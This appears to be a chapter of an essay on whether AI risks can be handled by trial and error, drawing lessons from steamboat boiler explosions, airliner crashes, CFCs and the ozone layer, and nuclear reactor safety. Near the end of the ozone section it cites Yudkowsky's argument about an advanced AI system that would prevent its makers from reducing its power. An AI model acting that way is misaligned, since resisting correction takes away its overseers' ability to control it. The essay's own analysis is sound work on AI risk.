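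Even an easy problem could be fatal if people had to solve it on the first attempt. Some who fear such an outcome use the steam engine as an example. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered road vehicle in 1769. Pumps had never needed brakes, and Cugnot left them out. According to a well-known story, he drove into a wall. Brakes are not hard to invent once somebody sees the need, but seventy years of experience with pumps would not have revealed the fault if everyone had depended on the first vehicle working.

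The equivalent for AI would be an alignment method that worked on one model but failed on a more capable successor because of a flaw that a little tinkering would have fixed. A developer might know the fix and skip it because a competitor was close behind. The steam engine also suggests how people could do better without a second attempt. Carters already knew how to slow a loaded wagon on a hill, so a builder who consulted them as well as pump makers could have learned about brakes before the vehicle moved.

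## Steam boilers and airliners: hazards controlled after many accidents

Unlike the builder of the first steam carriage, owners of steam boilers had thousands of earlier failures to learn from, yet Americans took about a century to bring boiler explosions under control. Airlines and their regulators have sometimes found and fixed a fatal fault within about two years, and flying has become safer in every decade since the 1960s. Both records fit the optimists' account of trial and error. How quickly each hazard was controlled depended largely on whether anyone had the power to order repairs.

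### Steamboats, 1816 to 1860

A boiler bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what its metal can bear, throwing out scalding steam and pieces of iron. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened on the *Washington*, near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The following year Philadelphia's city council appointed a committee on steamboat safety. The committee could not work out why boilers exploded, but it sensibly advised owners to test them much as gunmakers tested barrels, and to fit two safety valves, which let steam out when the pressure gets too high. Owners were to keep one valve locked to prevent tampering. The city passed this advice to the state legislature, which ignored it. Congress wrote similar measures into federal law thirty-five years later.

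Several states passed inspection laws in the 1820s and 1830s, but each law covered only travel within that state. In 1824 the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could regulate navigation on all the country's navigable waterways, but Congress was not yet willing to act.

Ignorance of why boilers exploded was also an obstacle. In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about sixty people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society of scientists and craftsmen in Philadelphia, to investigate the causes of explosions. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research.

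The Institute's team tested the popular explanations one at a time. Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. The team showed that the water did not split. A respected engineer held that water entering an overheated boiler turned instantly into steam and burst it. The team found that adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. Rivermen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The team gradually fed steam into a boiler in an abandoned quarry until it exploded. A second group built a machine to measure how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

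The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, twenty years after the *Washington* exploded. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law only in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April. Accounts of the death toll range from 120 to more than 180.

The law required every boiler to be inspected twice a year but set no criteria for the inspection. Boat owners paid the inspector five dollars per inspection, his only income from the work. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had certified boats without going on board, because the captain had told them everything was in order. The law provided no punishment for this and did not require a pressure test. The committee considered that test the only practical way to judge a boiler's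 strength, since an inspector could not see weak iron or strain around a rivet.

The committee also rejected the argument that owners would protect passengers out of self-interest. Owners worked through agents, who might judge their own performance by the dividends, and insurance reduced an owner's losses without reducing the danger to the public. Engineers risked their own lives but grew used to the risk. In Christiano's comparison, steamboat owners would resemble the AI companies rather than the aircraft makers, because their trade grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852 while boilers kept exploding.

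Knowledge spread slowly even after the experiments. The Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, apart from a serial version in its journal. In 1840 the Senate committee still thought that spray could flash into steam in overheated vapour and help burst a boiler, although the experiments had contradicted this. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents finally issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the research.

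The U.S. Congress passed a much stronger act in August 1852. It required inspectors to test the boilers of every passenger steamer with water pressure once a year. They had to test the high-pressure boilers common on western rivers at one and a half times the working pressure they would allow. They could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control. They also had to check that the pumps could feed the boilers while the boat stood still. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning, so most explosions happened at or near docks. A boat that failed inspection could not get the papers it needed to carry passengers.

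In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi estimated yearly explosion rates and traffic on the western rivers. The totals below are calculated from their estimates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
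|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 90 | 937 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Between the two laws, a mile of river travel became almost three times as safe, yet more people died each year because traffic grew faster than safety improved. Observers could have correctly seen steady learning in the death rate and a worsening problem in the newspapers. A letter-writer in Scientific American later recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" until the 1852 law. On the western rivers, sixteen explosions killed 238 people in 1852, and five explosions killed ten the next year.

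The historian John Burke's 1966 article on the same events described an unregulated system that failed until federal law gradually took over. Langlois and colleagues dispute part of this, having found that boilers had been getting safer per mile from the start through many small improvements by mechanics, boatbuilders and crews. By the late 1830s most western boats used the same basic engine, which helped because a better way to clean or feed one boiler worked on others.

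They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a clear one from the 1852 law. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 1860 would have been 0.37 explosions per 100 million person-miles. The rate had already fallen to 0.22 by 1853, so the law seems to have brought the improvement forward by at least seven years. Better pumps and glass water gauges, which spread shortly before the law passed, may explain some of the drop. Craftsmen could evidently improve boilers by trial and error without understanding why boilers exploded, but compulsory tests made the improvement much faster.

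### The Sultana and the boilers on land

The 1852 law did not prevent the worst explosion. On 27 April 1865 the steamer *Sultana* was carrying more than 2,200 people up the Mississippi, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons. Three of its four boilers exploded north of Memphis, killing more than 1,500 people, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

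Nobody established for certain what caused the *Sultana* explosion. Design World says the overloaded boat likely swayed, and water that was already too low in the boilers washed over hot metal. The Senate committee had described much the same danger twenty-five years earlier, when it warned about passengers crowding to one side of a boat. The *Sultana* had a legal capacity of 376, and most of the victims would not have been aboard if officials had enforced it.

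The 1852 act also covered only steamers that carried passengers. Factories, sawmills and railways used far more boilers, and hardly anyone inspected those. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) blamed most explosions on careless management and called for a stricter code. Some boilers exploded even when every precaution seemed to be in place, but the magazine described such cases as comparatively rare. In 1866 businessmen had founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured and so gained from preventing explosions, but owners did not have to buy its policies.

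Hartford recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). Woodworking mills accounted for 47 of the explosions, compared with 15 for steamboats, other vessels and dry docks combined. More than 2,000 boilers exploded over the following decade. Typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, so an owner who relied on experience with an older boiler could easily underestimate the strain on a new one.

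On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It tore through the four-storey wooden building, which collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. The boiler dated from 1890. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, the factory's chief engineer distrusted it and used it only reluctantly. He had connected it that day because the weather was cold. Although he had recognised the hazard, no rule obliged the company to retire the boiler.

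Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules two years later, after another explosion, at Lynn in 1906, had added to the pressure for a law. Ohio passed its own law in 1911. ASME began work on a national code the same year, under a chairman who had served on the Massachusetts board, according to Invention & Technology. Some boilermakers objected to limits on steam pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules. One manufacturer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. ASME published its code in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages on how to build boilers and what pressures to allow.

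A private society could write a code, but only a state could compel anybody to follow it. South Carolina did not do so until 2005, on the twentieth attempt in thirty years. Companies that used pressure equipment had opposed earlier bills, and a single state senator could block one. Supporters also lacked accident figures, because without a law nobody had to report accidents. The bill that passed covered boilers but not other pressure vessels. While it was before the legislature, an explosion in the state capital killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill.

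ASME calls the later safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding". ASME may not be impartial about its own code, but *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also credits codes and standards with making catastrophic failures rare. The lessons were useful beyond steam engines too, as designers of early nuclear reactors relied on the boiler code until ASME published a version for reactor vessels in 1963.

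### How airlines learn from crashes and near misses

Commercial aviation made learning from accidents routine. Under rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. Investigators examine wreckage, maintenance records and two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. They aim to prevent another accident, and the rules separate their work from any effort to assign blame. People are more willing to describe their mistakes when their accounts will not be used to prosecute them.

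The investigators then recommend changes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates but cannot compel anyone to adopt its advice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require changes by issuing airworthiness directives, which make a repair, an inspection or a new procedure a legal condition of flying the aircraft. Other countries have similar regulators, and an airline on one continent may have to fix a fault that investigators found on another.

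Near-miss reporting lets airlines learn before anyone dies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and barely cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. That failure led to the American system for reporting near misses.

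In 1976 the FAA and NASA therefore set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. NASA runs the system because pilots would hesitate to confess to the FAA, which can take away their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

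Reports help only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within about 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but moved the helicopter route only after the collision.

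Flying has still become much safer over the long term. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that accidents and attacks on commercial flights worldwide killed one passenger per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024). The risk fell by a factor of 39, roughly halving every decade. Barnett attributes this to extensive training, the work of bodies like the FAA and NTSB, and better technology, such as collision-avoidance systems.

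The improvement has been uneven. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 passengers in the weakest group died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the strongest. Airlines in both groups can read the same accident reports, so the gap suggests that knowing a remedy is not enough without the money, staff and regulators to apply it.

Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Eight of those accidents killed 394 people on board, up from 244 in 2024. ICAO, which uses different definitions, counted 387 deaths among about five billion passengers, according to the Russian news report *Количество авиакатастроф в 2025 году сократилось на 13%* (Popov, 2026). That is about one death per 13 million passengers, close to the average for 2018–2022.

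A single year's death toll is weak evidence of a trend because one crash can dominate it. The Air India crash on 12 June 2025 accounted for 241 of that year's onboard deaths, according to Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026). Airlines cannot act on lessons that investigators have not published, and IATA worried that late accident reports were holding back further improvement, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

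*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains how aviation succeeded even though engineers could not understand every danger in advance. Aircraft are too complicated, and serious crashes are too rare for engineers to learn much about each possible cause. But engineers can build in several layers of protection, so that one failure seldom destroys an aircraft. A fairly small number of competent organisations also operate standardised designs, which makes it easier to monitor them and pass on what they learn. The article adds that knowledge is weakest just after a major innovation.

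### The Comet and the 737 MAX

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It flew higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a much greater difference between the pressure inside and outside. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets, and engineers made some sixty modifications to address the causes they thought most likely, including an engine fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

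Investigators at Farnborough, the government's aircraft research centre, put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. In June, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split from a crack that began at the corner of an opening in its side. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes a small crack grow until the metal gives way. The wreckage that the navy had raised off Elba, from a Comet that had made about 1,290 pressurised flights, showed the same kind of failure.

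Unlike LeCun's imaginary engineers of 1960, de Havilland had tested its jet extensively, and a section of the Comet's cabin had survived at least 16,000 pressure cycles. But the engineers had earlier pumped the same section to about twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This slightly stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft they sold. The test was therefore misleading because of a distribution shift that nobody had thought important. Aircraft makers learned to test for fatigue more realistically, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

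Boeing's 737 MAX looked much less novel. It was a new version of an airliner that had been flying since 1967, and Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who knew the previous version would not need simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

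On 28 October 2018 this happened to a Lion Air crew in Indonesia. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Their report of the flight left out the most important symptoms. The next morning the aircraft took off with a different crew and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The system for learning from near misses did not work in the one day between this near miss and the crash.

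Within about two weeks, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had ordered them to remind pilots how to switch off the motor. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not corrected. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people. That crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail controls by hand.

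China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA approved a repaired version in November 2020. Before the grounding, the MAX had made well under a million flights, so its fatal crash rate was at least two per million, roughly ten times the worldwide rate in 2025. Both crashes fall within 2018–2022, the safest period in Barnett and Reig Torra's series. Passengers could therefore learn very little about a new model from the industry's excellent average.

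### How long each correction took

The four cases differ greatly in how long people took to find the cause after the first deaths, and then to impose an effective remedy.

| Hazard | From first deaths to an established cause | From established cause to effective compulsory action |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers on passenger steamers | 20 years (1816–1836) | 16 years (1852) |
| Boilers in factories | The steamboat research had already supplied the main findings by 1836 | 71 years (1907), and at first only in Massachusetts |
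| Comet, from the Elba crash | About 5 months (January–June 1954) | None, because the fleet was already on the ground |
| 737 MAX | About 2 weeks (October–November 2018) | 4 months to ground the fleet, 2 years to approve a repair |

The time available explains little of this. Thousands of boilers exploded in the seven decades after the Franklin Institute's report, but most factory owners still did not have to change anything. The Comet's investigators needed only months because they had recovered wreckage, another Comet to test and a government that could ground the rest. Regulators in 2019 had similar advantages, and once they decided to act, they grounded the MAX worldwide within days.

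LeCun's "decades" would therefore help with AI only if the five conditions for learning also held, including that someone had the power to take a dangerous system out of use. A few years might then be enough to fix some faults. Otherwise, AI could spread as steamboats did, with each use becoming safer while the total harm increased.

Even in aviation, people did not learn enough from one crash of the Comet or the MAX. After the Comet crash off Elba, engineers corrected faults that had not caused it. After the Lion Air crash of a MAX, the FAA knew the software was dangerous but trusted pilots to manage it for a few more months. A second crash exposed each mistake, 88 days later for the Comet and 132 days later for the MAX. Regulators could still act on what they learned because nearly all the other aircraft, and everyone who might fly in them, were unharmed.

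## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a global hazard with slow feedback

When manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930, they started a single trial on the whole planet. Regulators can ground a faulty airliner while other aircraft keep flying, but there is only one ozone layer. The layer, mostly between ten and twenty miles up in the stratosphere, absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A large loss of ozone would cause more skin cancer and eye disease and damage crops and sea life. Two chemists predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, before anyone had measured any harm. Governments agreed on worldwide limits thirteen years later, after a hole in the layer had appeared over Antarctica.

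### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs were introduced as a safety measure. Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and later in spray cans, air conditioners and foam. But the stability that made CFCs safe to use also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

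1. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, and almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. Over several years, air currents carry them up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

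Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. A ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps air there, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable chlorine compounds back into reactive chlorine, which destroys ozone within weeks when sunlight returns in spring.

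Early damage to the ozone layer would have been hard to detect, even for careful observers. Ozone levels can change by as much as 25 per cent from day to day, and they also vary by season and place. According to Morone and Woodhouse, most scientists therefore doubted that direct measurements could confirm a human effect until about 5 per cent of the ozone had gone. Illness would have revealed the damage even more slowly, because skin cancer can take decades to develop and doctors could not trace individual cases to spray cans.

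### A prediction and a partial ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to released CFCs. They found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would remove the chemicals, and concluded that they would break up in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Most of the research they drew on had nothing to do with finding threats. Morone and Woodhouse describe a network of scientists who followed their own rather esoteric interests and became an unplanned early warning system.

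Scientists could not wait for a measurable loss of ozone, so they tested parts of the theory separately. For example, if CFCs were releasing chlorine high up, some of it should form hydrogen chloride there. A team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California flew instruments on U-2 aircraft and balloons, and found more of the compound at high altitudes than lower down, so it could not simply have risen from the ground.

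CFC manufacturers, whose U.S. sales were worth $400 million to $450 million a year, wanted proof of the whole theory before any regulation. The American Chemical Society complained that restrictions would be the first regulation based entirely on "an unverified scientific prediction". Congress nevertheless authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1977 to restrict CFCs in sprays if it could reasonably anticipate a danger to health or welfare. The EPA banned most such uses in 1978, though it exempted some medical sprays. It did not restrict CFCs in refrigeration, partly because manufacturers said they had no economic substitute.

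Morone and Woodhouse regard this as a sensible way to gain time. The ban cut emissions where that was cheap, and scientists could use the delay to find out whether more expensive measures were necessary. In 1980 the EPA proposed the next step, a ceiling on total production, with manufacturers bidding for shares of it. The agency received about two thousand formal complaints, many from a coalition of some five hundred companies. In March 1982 it announced that it would soon propose a limit, but it did not propose one.

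By 1980 the only other countries that had banned CFC sprays were Sweden and Canada, though Denmark and Norway followed soon afterwards. The European Economic Community stopped the building of new CFC factories, but its existing ones had so much spare capacity that this made no real difference to emissions.

Meanwhile, scientists kept changing their estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose.

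| Date of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone | Assumptions or new findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 16.5% | Emissions stay at current rates |
| 1979 | At least 30% | CFC production grows 7% a year until 2000 |
| 1982 | 6–12% | Scientists had found unexpected sources of new ozone, including reactions involving aircraft exhaust |
| 1983 | 2–4% | Further new information about the chemistry |
| 1984–85 | About 15% | Use keeps growing, and loss accelerates once chlorine and other gases pass a certain level |

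The estimates differ partly because they rest on different guesses about future production, which atmospheric chemists had no special ability to predict. The panel behind the 1983 figure acknowledged that losses could reach 10 per cent by 2040 in some circumstances, but both it and the press emphasised the lower number. By then the models included about two hundred chemical reactions, more than twice as many as in 1974, so trusting them seemed reasonable.

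Morone and Woodhouse finished their account before the treaty, when the prospects for international action looked poor. CFC sales had started to rise sharply again in 1983, after almost a decade of decline. No country had acted against the other chemicals that destroy ozone. A few governments were still trying to persuade the majority to adopt tougher controls. The main diplomatic achievement was a 1985 pact in which countries agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again in 1987 to consider limits.

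### The Antarctic hole and the treaty

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley, a research station that had recorded ozone since the 1950s. Average October ozone had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and NASA's scientists had not yet published an explanation.

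Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) wrote in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat had proved "far worse than forecast". Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted where the worst damage would appear or how quickly. The models left out reactions on polar clouds, which hardly mattered in most of the stratosphere but dominated in the extreme cold over Antarctica. This was a distribution shift like the one that misled the Comet's engineers.

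Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, requiring industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet established its cause, and research aircraft were still flying through it that month to collect the decisive evidence. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had relied on models of the global ozone layer and had left the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. The hole probably still influenced the governments that sent the negotiators, though nobody can say how much.

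Halving emissions would not have been enough, because CFCs would still have entered the air faster than natural processes removed them. But the treaty allowed its members to tighten the limits as scientists learned more. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

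The substitutes needed correcting as well. The first ones, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damaged ozone, though less than the chemicals they replaced, so countries agreed to phase them out too. Their replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to reduce HFCs. This should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Trial and error worked well for the treaty and the substitutes because each mistake did less harm to the ozone layer than the one before it.

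### What a delay costs

The feedback lag was about 55 years, from the first sales of CFCs to the published discovery of the ozone hole. Stopping emissions also does not undo the damage right away, because the two most widely used CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, stay in the air for about 52 and 102 years on average.

A simple model shows how these delays combine. Suppose emissions of a chemical have been growing at a steady rate *g* for a long time, so the amount in the air grows at the same rate. A ban then ends all emissions, and the amount falls by a fraction 1/*τ* each year, where *τ* is the chemical's average lifetime. Delaying the ban by *D* years makes the amount in the air e^(*gD*) times as large when emissions stop. After the ban, the amount takes an extra *g* × *τ* × *D* years to fall to any given safe level.

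| Annual growth in emissions | Extra recovery time for CFC-11 if the ban comes 10 years later | Extra recovery time for CFC-12 if the ban comes 10 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 years | 30 years |
| 7% | 35 years | 69 years |

At 7 per cent growth, the rate in the more pessimistic 1979 estimate, waiting ten years for better evidence would add almost seventy years to the recovery from CFC-12. A real ban would take even longer to work, because old refrigerators and foam go on leaking. But sales fell for several years after 1974, so the actual delay added much less time to the recovery. The spray-can ban left most other uses alone, but it still helped by slowing the growth that makes waiting so harmful.

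### The recovery so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty covers, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme produce an official ozone assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

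People still have to wait a long time to learn whether the remedy is working. Outside the polar regions, ozone in 2017–2020 was 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 average and had been rising by only about 0.3 per cent a decade, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. The ozone hole varies much more than that with the weather, so people can learn very little about the treaty's effect from a single year. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. The hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

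Long-term monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had supposedly stopped making it. The extra emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would delay the Antarctic recovery by well over a decade.

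Other emissions are legal because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients, or feedstocks, for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that feedstock emissions have been larger than expected and are delaying the recovery. Together with space debris, these emissions could delay it by as much as a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

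Correcting such problems depends on instruments that governments may stop funding. The WMO warned in September 2026 that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The treaty's members met that November and discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

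### What would have happened without the treaty

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Compared with 1980, simulated ozone fell by 17 per cent by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Sunburn-causing ultraviolet light more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives. The EPA has estimated that the Montreal Protocol and its later amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

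The climate benefited too, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The treaty has prevented a quarter to a third of the rise in global temperature, depending on the period, according to *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*.

The larger estimates assume that nobody would have acted for decades as the damage grew. That is unlikely, since several countries had restricted CFCs before the treaty and a worsening ozone hole would have put more pressure on the others. The simulation shows how bad the hazard could have become, but the treaty itself probably prevented less damage than that.

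### Foresight, a warning and some luck

The ozone case is strong evidence that people can learn about a hazard without a disaster. Chemists identified the hazard from theory, and the United States restricted CFCs years before anyone had detected a loss of ozone. The case also shows that governments can agree on worldwide limits within a few years of seeming unwilling to.

But foresight alone had produced only a partial ban in a handful of countries, and by 1983 the best available models seemed to give people less reason to worry. The Antarctic measurements showed that the models were wrong. The hole was in effect a near miss, because the first severe damage occurred over a nearly uninhabited continent while the rest of the ozone layer was still mostly intact. If the damage had first become obvious everywhere at once, it would have been discovered much too late to correct cheaply.

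The economics also favoured a treaty. A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Spray cans could already use other gases. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, then revived it in 1986. The substitutes that made the treaty affordable therefore existed partly because companies expected limits on CFCs.

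Part of the luck was that industry had developed compounds based mainly on chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that he thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s if industry had developed similar bromine compounds instead. Atmospheric chemists did not yet know enough to explain such a hole.

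People had only one attempt with CFCs, but they could change course partway through because the damage grew with the amount in the air and stopped growing when emissions fell far enough. A developer of advanced AI could also change course if failures worsened gradually and the developer could still reduce the system's power after seeing the first failures. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system that would prevent its makers from reducing its power.

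## Nuclear power reactors: few severe accidents to learn from

A nuclear reactor accident can do most of its harm within days, whereas damage to the ozone layer built up over decades. The officials who wrote the first reactor safety rules therefore tried to make reactors that could survive mistakes, rather than planning to learn from full-scale accidents. Power reactors have since run for a combined total of more than 20,000 years, and the fuel has melted in only a few of them. These accidents have been too rare to learn much from, but they have happened several times as often as a leading official study predicted.

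### Designing for errors that nobody could foresee

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction, which heats water to make steam that turns a generator. After the chain reaction stops, the fuel still produces some heat because the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep decaying. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material.

American regulators could not handle reactor hazards as they handled pesticides, according to Morone and Woodhouse, because a single accident might do intolerable harm. Nor could they stage a realistic accident as a test. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the country's nuclear programme, set up a safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller. At first the committee relied mainly on keeping reactors far from people. It ruled that a planned test reactor was too large for a site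 just outside Chicago, and the AEC moved it to the Idaho desert. General Electric wanted to build another reactor near its laboratory in Schenectady, New York, so its scientists proposed enclosing the whole facility in a gas-tight steel sphere. Containment of this kind later became standard in American nuclear power stations.

Neither distance nor containment would work for submarines, whose crews could not escape and whose home ports were often large cities. Designers therefore concentrated on preventing accidents. They built parts to withstand much worse conditions than they expected, to leave a margin for error. They also added redundancy, so that if one pump or system failed, another could do its job. By the late 1950s the AEC required margins, redundancy and containment in reactors on land. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the aim was to build reactors that could tolerate errors rather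 than to eliminate every error.

This approach became harder to apply as reactors grew. The largest reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts of electricity, but by 1966 power companies were ordering reactors six times as powerful. If one of their cores melted, it might burn through the floor of the containment building. From 1967 the AEC therefore put more weight on prevention. When regulators trusted containment, they mainly had to ask whether the building would withstand the worst accident they considered credible. Now they had to anticipate every combination of faults that could melt a core, and someone could always suggest another. The extra requirements helped to make reactors far more expensive, but they didn't settle how safe a reactor had to be.

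### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from a reactor's main cooling loop. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated it had closed. Water boiled away through it, and an emergency system started to replace the loss. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they turned the system off. It took them more than two hours to discover the mistake. Later inspections showed that about half the core had melted.

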